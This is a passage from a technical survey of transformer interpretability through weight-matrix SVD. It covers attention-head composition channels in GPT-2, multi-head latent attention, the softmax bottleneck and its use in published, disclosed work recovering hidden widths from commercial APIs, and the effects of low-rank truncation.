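The method didn't find the known connection between heads 4.11 and 5.5. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token, and head 5.5 uses that head's output through key composition to continue repeated sequences. No component stood out for this pair. The signal may be spread over many components, in which case a search for a single outlier would miss it.

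To test whether the channels mattered, the researchers measured head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the wrong one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though the deletion had little effect in head 7.3. The reductions were modest partly because the other inhibition heads were still working. Keeping only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each head reduced it to 0.04.

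The strongest component was again a poor indicator of what a head contributes. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) automatically describes only the top three singular vectors on each of the query, key, value and output sides of a head, so it could miss components like these.

Merullo and colleagues then replaced the output of an inhibition head with a multiple of one component's write direction, which removed any information the head had collected from the prompt. Changing the multiple in one direction made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and changing it in the other made it attend less to the second, regardless of which name was correct. Other components and randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect. The channel therefore seems to carry a name's position (first or second) rather than the name itself.

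Interventions like this can be misleading. Makelov and colleagues had warned that changing activity along a chosen direction may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues copied the channel's activity between nearly identical prompts with different answers. They measured how much of the model's preference for the original answer disappeared, and how often the model switched to the other answer.

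| Direction changed | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline reported by Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0% |
| Inhibition channel found from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Direction optimised for this task | 111.5% | 45.1% |

In the middle column, 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. The channel found from the weights came close to the direction optimised for the task, which is good evidence that the model uses it here. However, the researchers already knew which heads to examine, so the result doesn't show that they could have found the circuit without that knowledge.

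A high composition score also doesn't guarantee that a connection matters for a given task. Component 8.3.0 composed most strongly with head 9.9, but it isn't part of the known circuit, and deleting it changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. The researchers looked for another role and found that head 8.3 attends to nouns that fit the current verb. For example, it attends to "pork" much more from "eating" than from "drinking". Average attention was about 35% for suitable nouns and 5% for unsuitable ones. But when they added a large multiple of the component's write direction to the residual stream, head 9.9's attention to the relevant word rose only from 9% to 12%, and results were inconsistent across examples. The weights show that the two heads could communicate through this component, but it is still uncertain what they communicate and when.

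### The same channel in longer lists

The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, particularly in lists, where they attend to items already mentioned. Merullo and colleagues designed a task around this behaviour. A prompt names several things to buy, such as a pencil, a cup and a bowl, then repeats all but one in a different order. The model has to supply the missing item. The lists had 3 to 20 items, with 250 prompts for each length.

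GPT-2 gets worse at choosing the correct item from a list as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last item whether or not it is correct. A single inhibition component could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last item. With three components, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the researchers could also direct attention to items in the middle. They tried every combination of component values from −100 to 100, in steps of 10, and recorded which item received the most attention at each of the 9,261 settings.

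The settings formed an orderly map, with a region for each item. Adding an item squeezed the regions together, and at around nine or ten items they began to break up. The researchers think this crowding helps explain why the model fails on long lists. It has to encode many positions in three dimensions and can't always select the right region.

Choosing settings from the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on three-item lists. On eight-item lists, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four items. These gains are evidence that the channel helps select items, but the method isn't a usable improvement to the model because the researchers needed to know the correct answer's position to choose the settings. The crowding explanation may not apply to larger models. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also do worse on longer lists,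 but their accuracy falls more slowly, and the researchers didn't test whether they use the same mechanism.

Pythia-160M has a similar channel, in which inhibition head 6.6 communicates with mover head 9.5 mainly through one component. So the arrangement isn't unique to GPT-2, although both models are very small by current standards.

### Several functions in one head

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi looked for separate functions within individual heads. They applied the SVD to the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, then trained a mask to find which singular directions the model needed for a task.

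An SVD of the weights alone would leave out GPT-2's bias vectors, so the researchers folded them into the matrices by appending a 1 to every activation vector. The bias then becomes an extra column, since Wx + b equals the matrix [W b] applied to (x, 1). For the query-key product, this gives a 769-by-769 matrix that still has rank 64. One of the added terms depends only on the query token, so it adds the same amount to every key's score and softmax cancels it. The drawback is that this term can still affect the singular vectors, even though it can't affect attention.

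The mask assigns each singular direction a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. In the query-key products, a direction with a mask of 0 is removed. In the other matrices, its activity is replaced with activity from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer, so the input stays realistic but carries the wrong information.

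The experiments covered three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first. KL divergence measures how far the predictions moved from those of the full model, with 0 meaning no change.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match with full model |
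|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |

A few percent of the directions preserved most of the model's performance on pronouns. The indirect-object result is weaker, with accuracy falling by nine percentage points. On years, the masked model often chose a different answer from the full model, but this is not necessarily an error because many years are valid.

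The masks were optimised for each task, so the results show that a small set of directions is enough for that task, but not that each direction has a meaning. The researchers tested the masks on new prompts, but these had the same form as the training prompts. The masks did better than keeping the strongest directions or a random selection, which is unsurprising because neither alternative was tuned to the task.

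A mask near zero doesn't prove that a direction is inactive either. On the year task, one direction in head 9.1 gave its highest attention to the relevant year token in 90.9% of prompts, yet its mask was about 0.00003. Another did so in 81.5% of prompts and had a mask of 1. Several directions in this head favour the same token, so the penalty may have removed one that the others could replace.

The claim that a single head has several functions relies largely on which words activate each direction. In head 9.6, the direction said to separate people from actions clearly does so, averaging +3.5 on names and −4.4 on verbs. The evidence is less clear for a direction said to mark important entities. "Kevin" scores 5.2 at its first mention but only 2.1 at its second, below the 2.9 to 3.9 for "and". In head 10.0, a direction said to favour indirect objects ranks the correct name higher in only 54–59%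 of cases, compared with 50% for guessing between two names. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes in the model as a whole.

The pronoun task provides more direct evidence. The researchers found directions in the output-value products whose token lists contained mainly masculine or feminine words. Replacing the activity along these directions with its average on prompts of the opposite gender switched 83.5% of "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" answers to "he". Doubling the directions' strength raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and both reached 100% at five times the original strength. The directions can control the answer, but the claim that swapping them flips every answer is true only with amplification. The researchers also added the change directly to the final residual stream, so they didn't test how the signal would pass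 through later layers.

One direction in head 11.7 shows why a list of top tokens isn't enough to identify a direction's role. It had a large singular value (22.07), and its top tokens were "herself", "Her" and similar words. But its average activity was almost the same on masculine prompts (0.755) as on feminine ones (0.774), and its mask was close to zero. The direction promotes feminine words, but it doesn't help the model determine when to use them.

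### Tracing the signals in a single prompt

Composition scores use only the weights, so they can't show which channels are active on a given prompt. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) combines the weights with the model's activations. It calculates how much each of the 64 singular components of a query-key product adds to the attention score between two tokens.

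Franco and Crovella kept the largest contributions as the signal and treated the rest as noise, defining the noise as the largest set that sums to zero or less. For example, if the contributions were 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would sum to −1 and count as noise, leaving 9 and 6 as the signal. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had 20 contributions or fewer, and often only two or three. The pattern also held on ordinary text unrelated to the names task. As with the earlier counts for Pythia, cancelling terms may make the scores look more concentrated than they are.

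Not every head is well described as a narrow channel, because the number of parts a head used varied with its job. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six, and head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense because checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them along many dimensions.

To trace a signal backwards, the researchers measured how much each earlier head had written along the directions in use. Many heads seemed to contribute to the mover heads until they applied this filter, which made head 8.6 stand out, in agreement with the known circuit. They then repeated the process for each head they found. Of the heads in the most frequently used part of the resulting network, 52% belonged to the circuit described by Wang and colleagues, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit. The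 other 48% could be mistakes or parts of the mechanism that the earlier study missed.

Interventions supported many of the connections. Removing a signal usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it usually made the model better, even though removing it at the later head's input typically changed the residual vector's length by less than 1%. For comparison, the researchers made the same changes along an equal number of randomly chosen singular directions that the head wasn't using.

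Layer normalisation adds a further complication because it rescales the residual stream before each head reads it. Some of its steps are fixed, so researchers can build them into the weight matrices. But it also divides the vector at each token by a measure of the vector's size. If other components make the vector twice as large, the same signal arrives at half the strength. Composition scores can't account for this because the size depends on the prompt. Franco and Crovella used the actual scaling for each token. Other layers may also alter a signal on the way. They found that removing a signal where it was written sometimes had a different effect from removing it only at the later head's input.

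A successor method, ACC++, uses smaller units of analysis. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) considered every pairing of an earlier component with one singular direction of the later head. They ranked these pairs by estimated effect on attention after softmax, then removed them one by one until the head no longer attended strongly to the chosen token. Most of the resulting signals used only one singular direction. For the names task in GPT-2 small, the average number of connections fell from 639 with their previous method to 154. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 7,086 to 215.

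ACC++ also works on models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys. Merullo and colleagues couldn't calculate query and key composition scores for these models because the rotation makes the combined query-key matrix change with the distance between tokens. ACC++ instead applies an equivalent change to the token vectors, so each head keeps one query-key matrix. The analysis then depends on the positions of the tokens in a particular prompt, unlike a score based only on weights.

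Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the text that activated it most strongly. A judge model then checked whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a vague description can pass if it fits the selected passages more often than chance. The lower figure for the largest model is a concern for applying the approach to much bigger ones, although three models from different families aren't enough to establish a trend. The traces stop at MLPs, so they can't show how an MLP produced a signal that a head later used.

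The traces showed a problem with treating the names task as having a single circuit, because the signals in GPT-2 small depended on which name came first. When the correct name came second, head 9.9 relied on a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which four earlier heads had written to that name. When it came first, the head used more general signals about sentence structure. The head did the same job both times, but its combined input signals pointed in partly opposite directions. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

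In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared many components, but some signals were specific to one language. Averaging over prompts to find a circuit can therefore identify the right heads but mix different ways the model uses them.

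## Layers built as factors: latent attention and the output layer

An ordinary attention head reads only a small part of the residual stream, but the heads in a layer can together read all of it. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads reads 64 dimensions through its key matrix, and 12 × 64 = 768, the full width of the stream. DeepSeek's large models instead use multi-head latent attention (MLA), in which the keys and values of all the heads in a layer come from one shared down-projection.

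MLA is built this way to save memory. While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer, with 128 numbers per key and per value, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers for every token in every layer, while MLA stores 576.

### One down-projection for 128 heads

The technical report that DeepSeek (2024) published for this model gives the residual stream a width of 7,168. An MLA layer turns each token's vector h into keys and values in four steps:

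1. A down-projection maps h to a latent c of 512 numbers.
2. Each head multiplies c by two up-projections of its own, which gives a content key and a value of 128 numbers each.
3. A separate matrix maps h to 64 more numbers, and the layer rotates them by an amount that depends on the token's position. All heads share the resulting rotary key.
4. Each head joins its content key to the rotary key, so its full key has 192 numbers.

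Queries pass through their own 1,536-dimensional bottleneck, from which each head computes a content query and a rotary query. The attention score is the dot product of the content parts plus the dot product of the rotary parts.

The vector h affects the keys and values only through the 512 latent numbers and the 64 numbers that become the rotary key. Stacked together, the two matrices that produce these numbers have 576 rows and 7,168 columns, so their null space has at least 6,592 dimensions. If two inputs differ only within this null space, all 128 heads compute the same content keys and values for both, and the same rotary key if the inputs are at the same position. The rotation and DeepSeek-V3's rescaling of the latent to a standard size can't add any directions, because both act only on the projected numbers. Values come from the latent alone, so they depend on at most 512 directions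 of h.

The limit of 576 applies to what a token can pass on to later tokens. The token's own query reads up to 1,536 directions, so the layer as a whole can read up to 2,112. A large change along a direction outside this set still affects the layer, because it changes the normalisation of the layer's input.

Other designs save memory by making several heads share the same keys and values. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these designs with MLA. The first three rows below show what a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions would store and read under each design.

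| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Most directions that keys and values can read |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 128 heads | 32,768 | 7,168 (all) |
| Eight sets of keys and values, each shared by 16 heads | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| One set shared by all heads | 256 | 256 |
| MLA | 576 | 576 |

Within a layer, an earlier token can influence a later one only through the numbers stored for it, so the count of those numbers is also the maximum number of directions the layer can read from that token.

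MLA is more like the third design than one would expect from its 128 sets of up-projections. If Uᵢ is the key up-projection of head i and qᵢ is its content query, then qᵢᵀ(Uᵢc) = (Uᵢᵀqᵢ)ᵀc, so the head can apply Uᵢᵀ to the query instead of applying Uᵢ to the latent c. The value up-projection can likewise be merged into the output matrix. As *TransMLA* (2025) points out, every head then uses the latent as both its key and its value.

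The heads still differ in which parts of the latent they use. Each content key depends on at most 128 of the latent's 512 dimensions. Only four heads could use 128 dimensions each without overlap, compared with 56 ordinary heads in a stream of this width. With 128 heads, the parts they use are likely to overlap a good deal, so a direction that one head reads is probably available to many others.

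Because the heads in a layer share this projection, a researcher can check once for the whole layer whether an earlier head's write direction can reach the layer's keys and values, by measuring how much of the direction lies in the 576-dimensional readable space. A random direction would have about 8% of its squared length there. If a write direction has almost none, no head in the layer can read it through keys or values, though queries might still read it.

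The separate rotary key also helps, because rotating whole keys prevented Merullo and colleagues from calculating query and key composition scores in some models. DeepSeek had to avoid the same problem for efficiency. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) explains that rotating the compressed keys would prevent engineers from merging the up-projections into neighbouring matrices. Because only the 64 shared numbers rotate, the content part of each head has a single query-key product that is fixed except for the rescaling of the latents, so researchers can take its SVD.

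The individual latent numbers still have no guaranteed meaning. The rescaling step prevents the up-projections from undoing most changes of basis, but not rotations, because they don't change a vector's length. Once the rescaling's fixed multipliers are folded into the up-projections, one could rotate the latent and undo the rotation in the up-projections, which would change the coordinates but not the model's outputs.

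### What a small model keeps in its latents

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) describe their work as the first interpretability study of MLA. They trained a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters, a 512-dimensional residual stream and 128-dimensional latents. They first trained it on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple short stories.

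These results for layer 12 come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. If a probe can predict a property from the latent, the down-projection has preserved that property.

| Property | Accuracy from latent (%) | Accuracy from residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5 | 95.5 |
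| Part of speech | 89.1 | 97.5 |
| Which token it is | 73.4 | 96.5 |
| Position in the passage (16 ranges) | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Next token | 19.7 | 40.1 |

S and colleagues conclude that the latent holds content and discards position, which the rotary key handles. The claim about content is plausible, but most words in a story don't refer to characters, so a probe that always predicted "no" might also score well. The claim about position is too strong, because the probe identified the correct range out of 16 more than three times as often as the 6.25% expected from guessing. Position was also hard to predict from the residual stream, so there was less to discard. A random projection from 512 numbers to 128 would lose information too, and comparing it with the trained one would help show what the model had learned to keep.

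On average, 59 of the down-projections' 128 singular directions accounted for 99% of the sum of squared singular values, and 17 accounted for 90%, so their effective rank was below their width. S and colleagues infer that the bottleneck is wider than it needs to be and suggest narrowing it in some layers, but they didn't test a narrower model. The spectrum alone isn't enough to support that inference, because a direction that is weak in the down-projection may still matter if it carries large activations or the up-projections amplify it.

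Layer 15 had the highest effective rank, 88, and the highest score on a measure of importance. Layer 7 had nearly as high a rank, 85, but one of the lowest scores. To calculate the scores, the researchers added noise to a few early tokens and multiplied the change in each layer's latents by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Within a trial, that drop is the same for every layer, so the scores differ only in how much each layer's latents changed. The measure therefore can't show which layer's latents the prediction depended on.

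The study's most surprising result is that all five induction heads the researchers detected were in layer 12. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. The researchers suggest that the shared latent makes such heads more likely to cluster in one layer, since keys and values come from the same compressed vector, but they acknowledge that this is a guess. They trained one model once, with no ordinary-attention model of the same size for comparison, and DeepSeek-V3 is more than 5,800 times larger. The probes show which properties the latent contains but don't divide it into features.

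### The output layer and the softmax bottleneck

Nearly every language model has another narrow factor at its end. The unembedding W turns the final hidden vector h, which has d numbers, into token scores called logits, and softmax turns those into probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a hidden width of 7,168, so its logit vectors occupy at most 7,168 of about 128,000 dimensions. Here the restriction is on the layer's output, because the unembedding can read every direction of h but cannot produce most combinations of logits.

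Suppose a model has a single hidden number h and three tokens, "hot", "warm" and "cold", whose rows in W are 1, 0 and −1. The logits are (h, 0, −h), so raising the logit of "hot" lowers that of "cold" by the same amount. "Warm" can never be the single most likely token, because "hot" has the largest logit when h is positive, "cold" has the largest when h is negative, and all three tie when h is zero. A token in a large model can have the same problem if its row lies inside the convex hull of other tokens' rows, though Grivas and colleagues found that this is rare in practice.

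Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) turned this restriction into a general argument in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They consider a matrix A with a row for every possible context and a column for every token, where each entry is the true log-probability of that token in that context. The model's logits form the matrix HWᵀ, where each row of H is the hidden vector for one context and each row of W belongs to one token. The rank of HWᵀ can't exceed d.

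The model can be right even if the two tables differ, because adding the same number to all the logits in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged. But these shifts change the rank of a matrix by at most one. So if d is less than rank(A) − 1, the model must give the wrong probabilities in at least one context, however powerful the network that computes H.

The argument matters only if A has a high rank, which nobody can check directly because the true probabilities of a language can't be measured. Yang and colleagues argue that the rank is probably high because predictions depend on context in many ways. For example, "north" is often followed by "Korea" in an article about world politics, but not in a textbook on American history. If A had a rank of a few hundred, every row would be a weighted sum of a few hundred basic patterns, and Yang and colleagues know of nothing in linguistics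 that corresponds to such patterns.

They tested the idea by replacing the single softmax with a weighted average of 15 softmaxes. The logarithm of an average of probabilities is not a linear function of the hidden vectors, so the limit on rank disappears. As a control, they averaged the hidden vectors before a single softmax, which adds similar components but keeps the limit. The table gives results on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the text, so lower is better.

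| Output layer | Hidden width | Measured rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 400 | 400 | 58.95 |
| Hidden vectors averaged, then one softmax | 280 | 280 | 57.55 |
| Average of 15 softmaxes | 280 | 9,981 | 55.97 |

Almost half of the improvement also appeared in the control, so that part didn't depend on rank. On a second collection, WikiText-2, the control was slightly worse than one softmax, while the average of 15 was better by about two points. The new output layer also gave no benefit when models predicted single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for the bottleneck to matter. These results are reasonable evidence that the limit hurt the models of 2017. It is less clear how much the limit hurts a model whose hidden width is in the thousands. A rank of 9,981 also includes every direction above rounding error, however little it contributes.

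### Measuring a hidden width from outside

Because of the output bottleneck, someone who can collect a model's complete logit vectors can work out the width of its hidden layer, even if the company selling access keeps the design secret. As they collect vectors for different prompts, the rank of the collection grows with each new vector until it reaches d, the hidden width, and then stops. In practice, rounding errors keep the remaining singular values slightly above zero, so researchers look for the point where the values suddenly drop.

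Two groups published this observation in March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first tested it on six open models. For five, the measured width was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757. At higher numerical precision, all 768 dimensions appeared, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the others. A model's outputs can therefore show how many dimensions it uses noticeably, which may be fewer than its design allows.

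With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then measured five of its commercial models, and OpenAI confirmed that the results were exact.

| Model | Hidden width |
|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 |
| babbage | 2,048 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 |
| Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Withheld at OpenAI's request |

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the width of another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, since corrupted outputs can only increase the apparent rank and designers traditionally choose powers of two. The first reason is sound, but the second is weak because babbage-002, GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 all have widths that aren't powers of two. So the measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650,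 and 4,096 is a plausible guess.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the subspace to identify models, since it differs even between models of the same width. An output from one Pythia-70M checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. An outsider could use this to check which model a company is running. If the outputs change but the subspace doesn't, the company may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a LoRA update to the unembedding might show up as a low-rank change in the subspace, though they didn't test this.

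Both groups relied on services that returned some token probabilities and let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Google and OpenAI restricted these features after Carlini and colleagues warned them. According to the researchers' web summary of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, OpenAI made its change on 3 March 2024. At about that time, users in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed that their adjustments no longer affected the returned probabilities, although they could now see the top 20 tokens instead of five. Finlayson and colleagues consider such restrictions unnecessary, partly because outsiders can use the same information to detect unannounced changes to a model.

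In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from just 20 log-probabilities. They found that OpenAI had moved from 32-bit numbers in GPT-4 to a 16-bit format in GPT-4o. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits can also predict, better than chance, properties of the input that the user hadn't asked the model about.

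### What the outputs leave undetermined

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the unembedding of ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total, but only up to an unknown transformation. For each model they obtained WG, where W is the true unembedding and G is an unknown invertible d-by-d matrix. Any product of two factors has this ambiguity, and here G in the unembedding cancels G⁻¹ in the hidden vectors. They prove that no number of queries can determine W exactly, because a transformer with a different unembedding can give identical outputs if its other weights are changed to compensate. They report that the recovered weights were almost identical to the real ones after choosing the G that gives the best match, which requires the real weights.

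This transformation preserves some facts about the tokens. In the earlier example, the row for "warm" is halfway between the rows for "hot" and "cold", and it stays halfway whatever G is. This is why Finlayson and colleagues could propose finding, without seeing a model's weights, tokens that it can never rank first. The transformation can change the angles between rows, though. The rows (1,0) and (0,1) are perpendicular, but a G with rows (1,1) and (0,1) turns them into (1,1) and (0,1), whose cosine similarity is 0.71. An outsider who compared the recovered rows would conclude that the two tokens were related.

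In theory the ambiguity is smaller than this. Carlini and colleagues show that normalisation before the unembedding leaves only a rotation undetermined, but they have no efficient way to recover W up to that rotation. Finlayson and colleagues suggest assuming that all rows of W have the same length, which might reduce the ambiguity to a rotation if the assumption holds. Angles between token vectors would then be correct, because rotations preserve them. A researcher would still not know the directions along which the model's earlier layers write, which are needed to say what any direction in the hidden vector represents.

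## Truncated weight matrices: what the weak directions do

Even a full-rank weight matrix, such as one in an MLP, can be approximated by a low-rank one that keeps only the SVD components with the largest singular values. Many compression methods use this approximation to save memory, and the model's behaviour afterwards is evidence of what the discarded components did.

### The best approximation of the weights

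Let Wₖ be the sum of the k strongest rank-one parts of W. The Eckart–Young theorem is the result, mentioned earlier, that no other matrix of that rank is closer to W in total squared error. The error that remains is

‖W − Wₖ‖² = σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …

Truncating a weight matrix saves memory only if it removes many of the directions. If k directions are kept, the two factors of an m-by-n matrix hold k(m + n) numbers instead of mn, as with LoRA. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) uses this comparison to measure compression. For a square matrix of side 4,096, the factors take up less space only if k is below 2,048, so an engineer has to discard more than half of the directions.

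The truncation in the theorem minimises the error in the weights, which can be very different from the error in the layer's output. Take W = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first input by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the two inputs are independent and have mean zero, with variances of 0.0001 and 1. Multiplying an input by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so the strong direction contributes only 0.01 to the output variance, while the weak one contributes 1.

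| Direction deleted | Squared error in the weights | Output variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (singular value 10) | 100 | 0.01 |
| Weak (singular value 1) | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary truncation to rank one would delete the weak direction and lose 99% of the output variance.

To correct for this, researchers weight the error by the activations the layer receives. If Ŵ is the approximation and G is the average of xxᵀ over a sample of real inputs, the average squared error in the output is

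E‖Wx − Ŵx‖² = tr[(W − Ŵ) G (W − Ŵ)ᵀ].

This equals the ordinary error when G is the identity matrix. For any invertible G, the best approximation of a given rank comes from truncating the SVD of WG^½ and multiplying the result by G^−½. In the example, WG^½ = diag(0.1, 1), so the order of the two directions reverses and truncation keeps the correct one.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, minimise this error for the same reason: minimising the ordinary error can use limited capacity on directions the model rarely encounters. However, directions that matter only for rare inputs will look unimportant if the sample doesn't include those inputs. This undermines the main appeal of reading weights for interpretability, which was that it covered untested inputs. Compressing several layers also changes the inputs, because each layer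 receives slightly altered activations from the ones before it. *AA-SVD* (2026) criticises many activation-aware methods for ignoring this shift.

### When truncation improved the answers

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported in *The Truth is in There* that truncating a single matrix could make a language model more accurate without further training. They called the method layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. They first tested it on GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, using CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's native language.

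Removing most of the rank of the query, key, value and output matrices in the attention layers had little effect on the answers. Truncating the MLP input and output matrices did harm in the early layers but began to help at around layer 20. The best result came from truncating the last layer's MLP input matrix. Keeping 1% of its rank, about 40 of 4,096 directions, raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%.

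Sharma and colleagues then looked for the best truncation for other tasks and models. They searched both MLP matrices in every layer at seven levels of truncation, chose the best setting on a fifth of the data, and tested it on the rest. These are some of the accuracies before and after truncation, in percent.

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (CounterFact) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
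| Questions with longer answers (HotPotQA) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| Judging whether claims are true (FEVER) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |

On factual questions, the other two models gained only two points. The best layer to truncate also varied from task to task, so the gains did not come from one general improvement to the model. In GPT-J, truncating MLP input matrices raised perplexity on ordinary text from 4.8 to 5.0, so the model became slightly worse at predicting text, the task it was trained for.

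To find out what the removed parts encoded, Sharma and colleagues examined questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation. The full model had mostly answered these with common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the weak parts of the matrix, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right type. The facts that truncation recovered tended to be rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that the full model produces a generic word because the strong and weak parts lead to different, conflicting answers.

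Two of the paper's checks weaken this explanation. Setting the smallest individual weights in late MLP layers to zero gave a similar improvement, although that doesn't involve singular directions. Removing the layer entirely was also better than keeping the full matrix, though not as good as truncating it. Much of the gain may therefore come from weakening a late MLP, whatever the method.

The scoring could also have exaggerated the gain, because GPT-J had to give the answer as its next token. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. Truncation changed these to 3% and 30%. But the full model still named the right country in its complete answer, "Madrid is located in the north of Spain". It also answered "Spain" when the prompt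 ended in "the country of". Some of GPT-J's apparent gain in knowledge could likewise be a change in phrasing.

### Why late MLPs favour common words

Chen and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer to study where the common words come from. Each sequence had its own correct answer, which followed a trigger token half the time. Otherwise, the same meaningless token followed the trigger in every sequence. The model therefore had to find the answer in the context, but it could learn the link between the trigger and the meaningless token as a fixed rule.

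The second MLP learned the fixed rule early in training, and attention learned to find the answer later. With that MLP removed, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 98%. In models without MLPs, the value matrix had to store both kinds of information. In a simplified version, Chen and colleagues proved that the weakest non-zero singular direction stores the rule, so truncation removes the rule and leaves the correct answer.

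Here a weak direction clearly stores what a researcher might call noise, although the full model was predicting its training data correctly, since the meaningless token did appear there half the time. Truncation made the model better at a different task. The same could be true of GPT-J, whose answers improved while its predictions of ordinary text got worse.

The benefit also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested three larger models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. The table gives percent accuracy before and after truncating MLPs.

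| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helped all three models with one or two examples and hurt all three with four or eight. Perhaps the extra examples already steer the model away from generic continuations, leaving only the damage from truncation.

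### Small singular values that training shaped

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found evidence against treating the parts of a weight matrix with small singular values as less important or noisy as a general rule. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up to LASER, still describes them that way.

The method uses random matrix theory, which predicts the band that a large matrix's singular values fall within if its entries are independent random numbers. Models start training with random weights, so singular values outside the band are a sign that training has shaped those directions. In Pythia-410M, the MLP matrices had singular values both above and below the band. The read directions for the largest and smallest singular values also matched directions in which the layer's inputs vary, while those for singular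 values in the middle matched much less. For the smallest singular values, this match appeared only late in training.

Staats and colleagues then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. In the query, key and value matrices, the increase became smaller towards the smallest singular values.

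They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that small singular values become vital mainly through fine-tuning, which would explain why Sharma and colleagues, who did no fine-tuning, could remove them safely.

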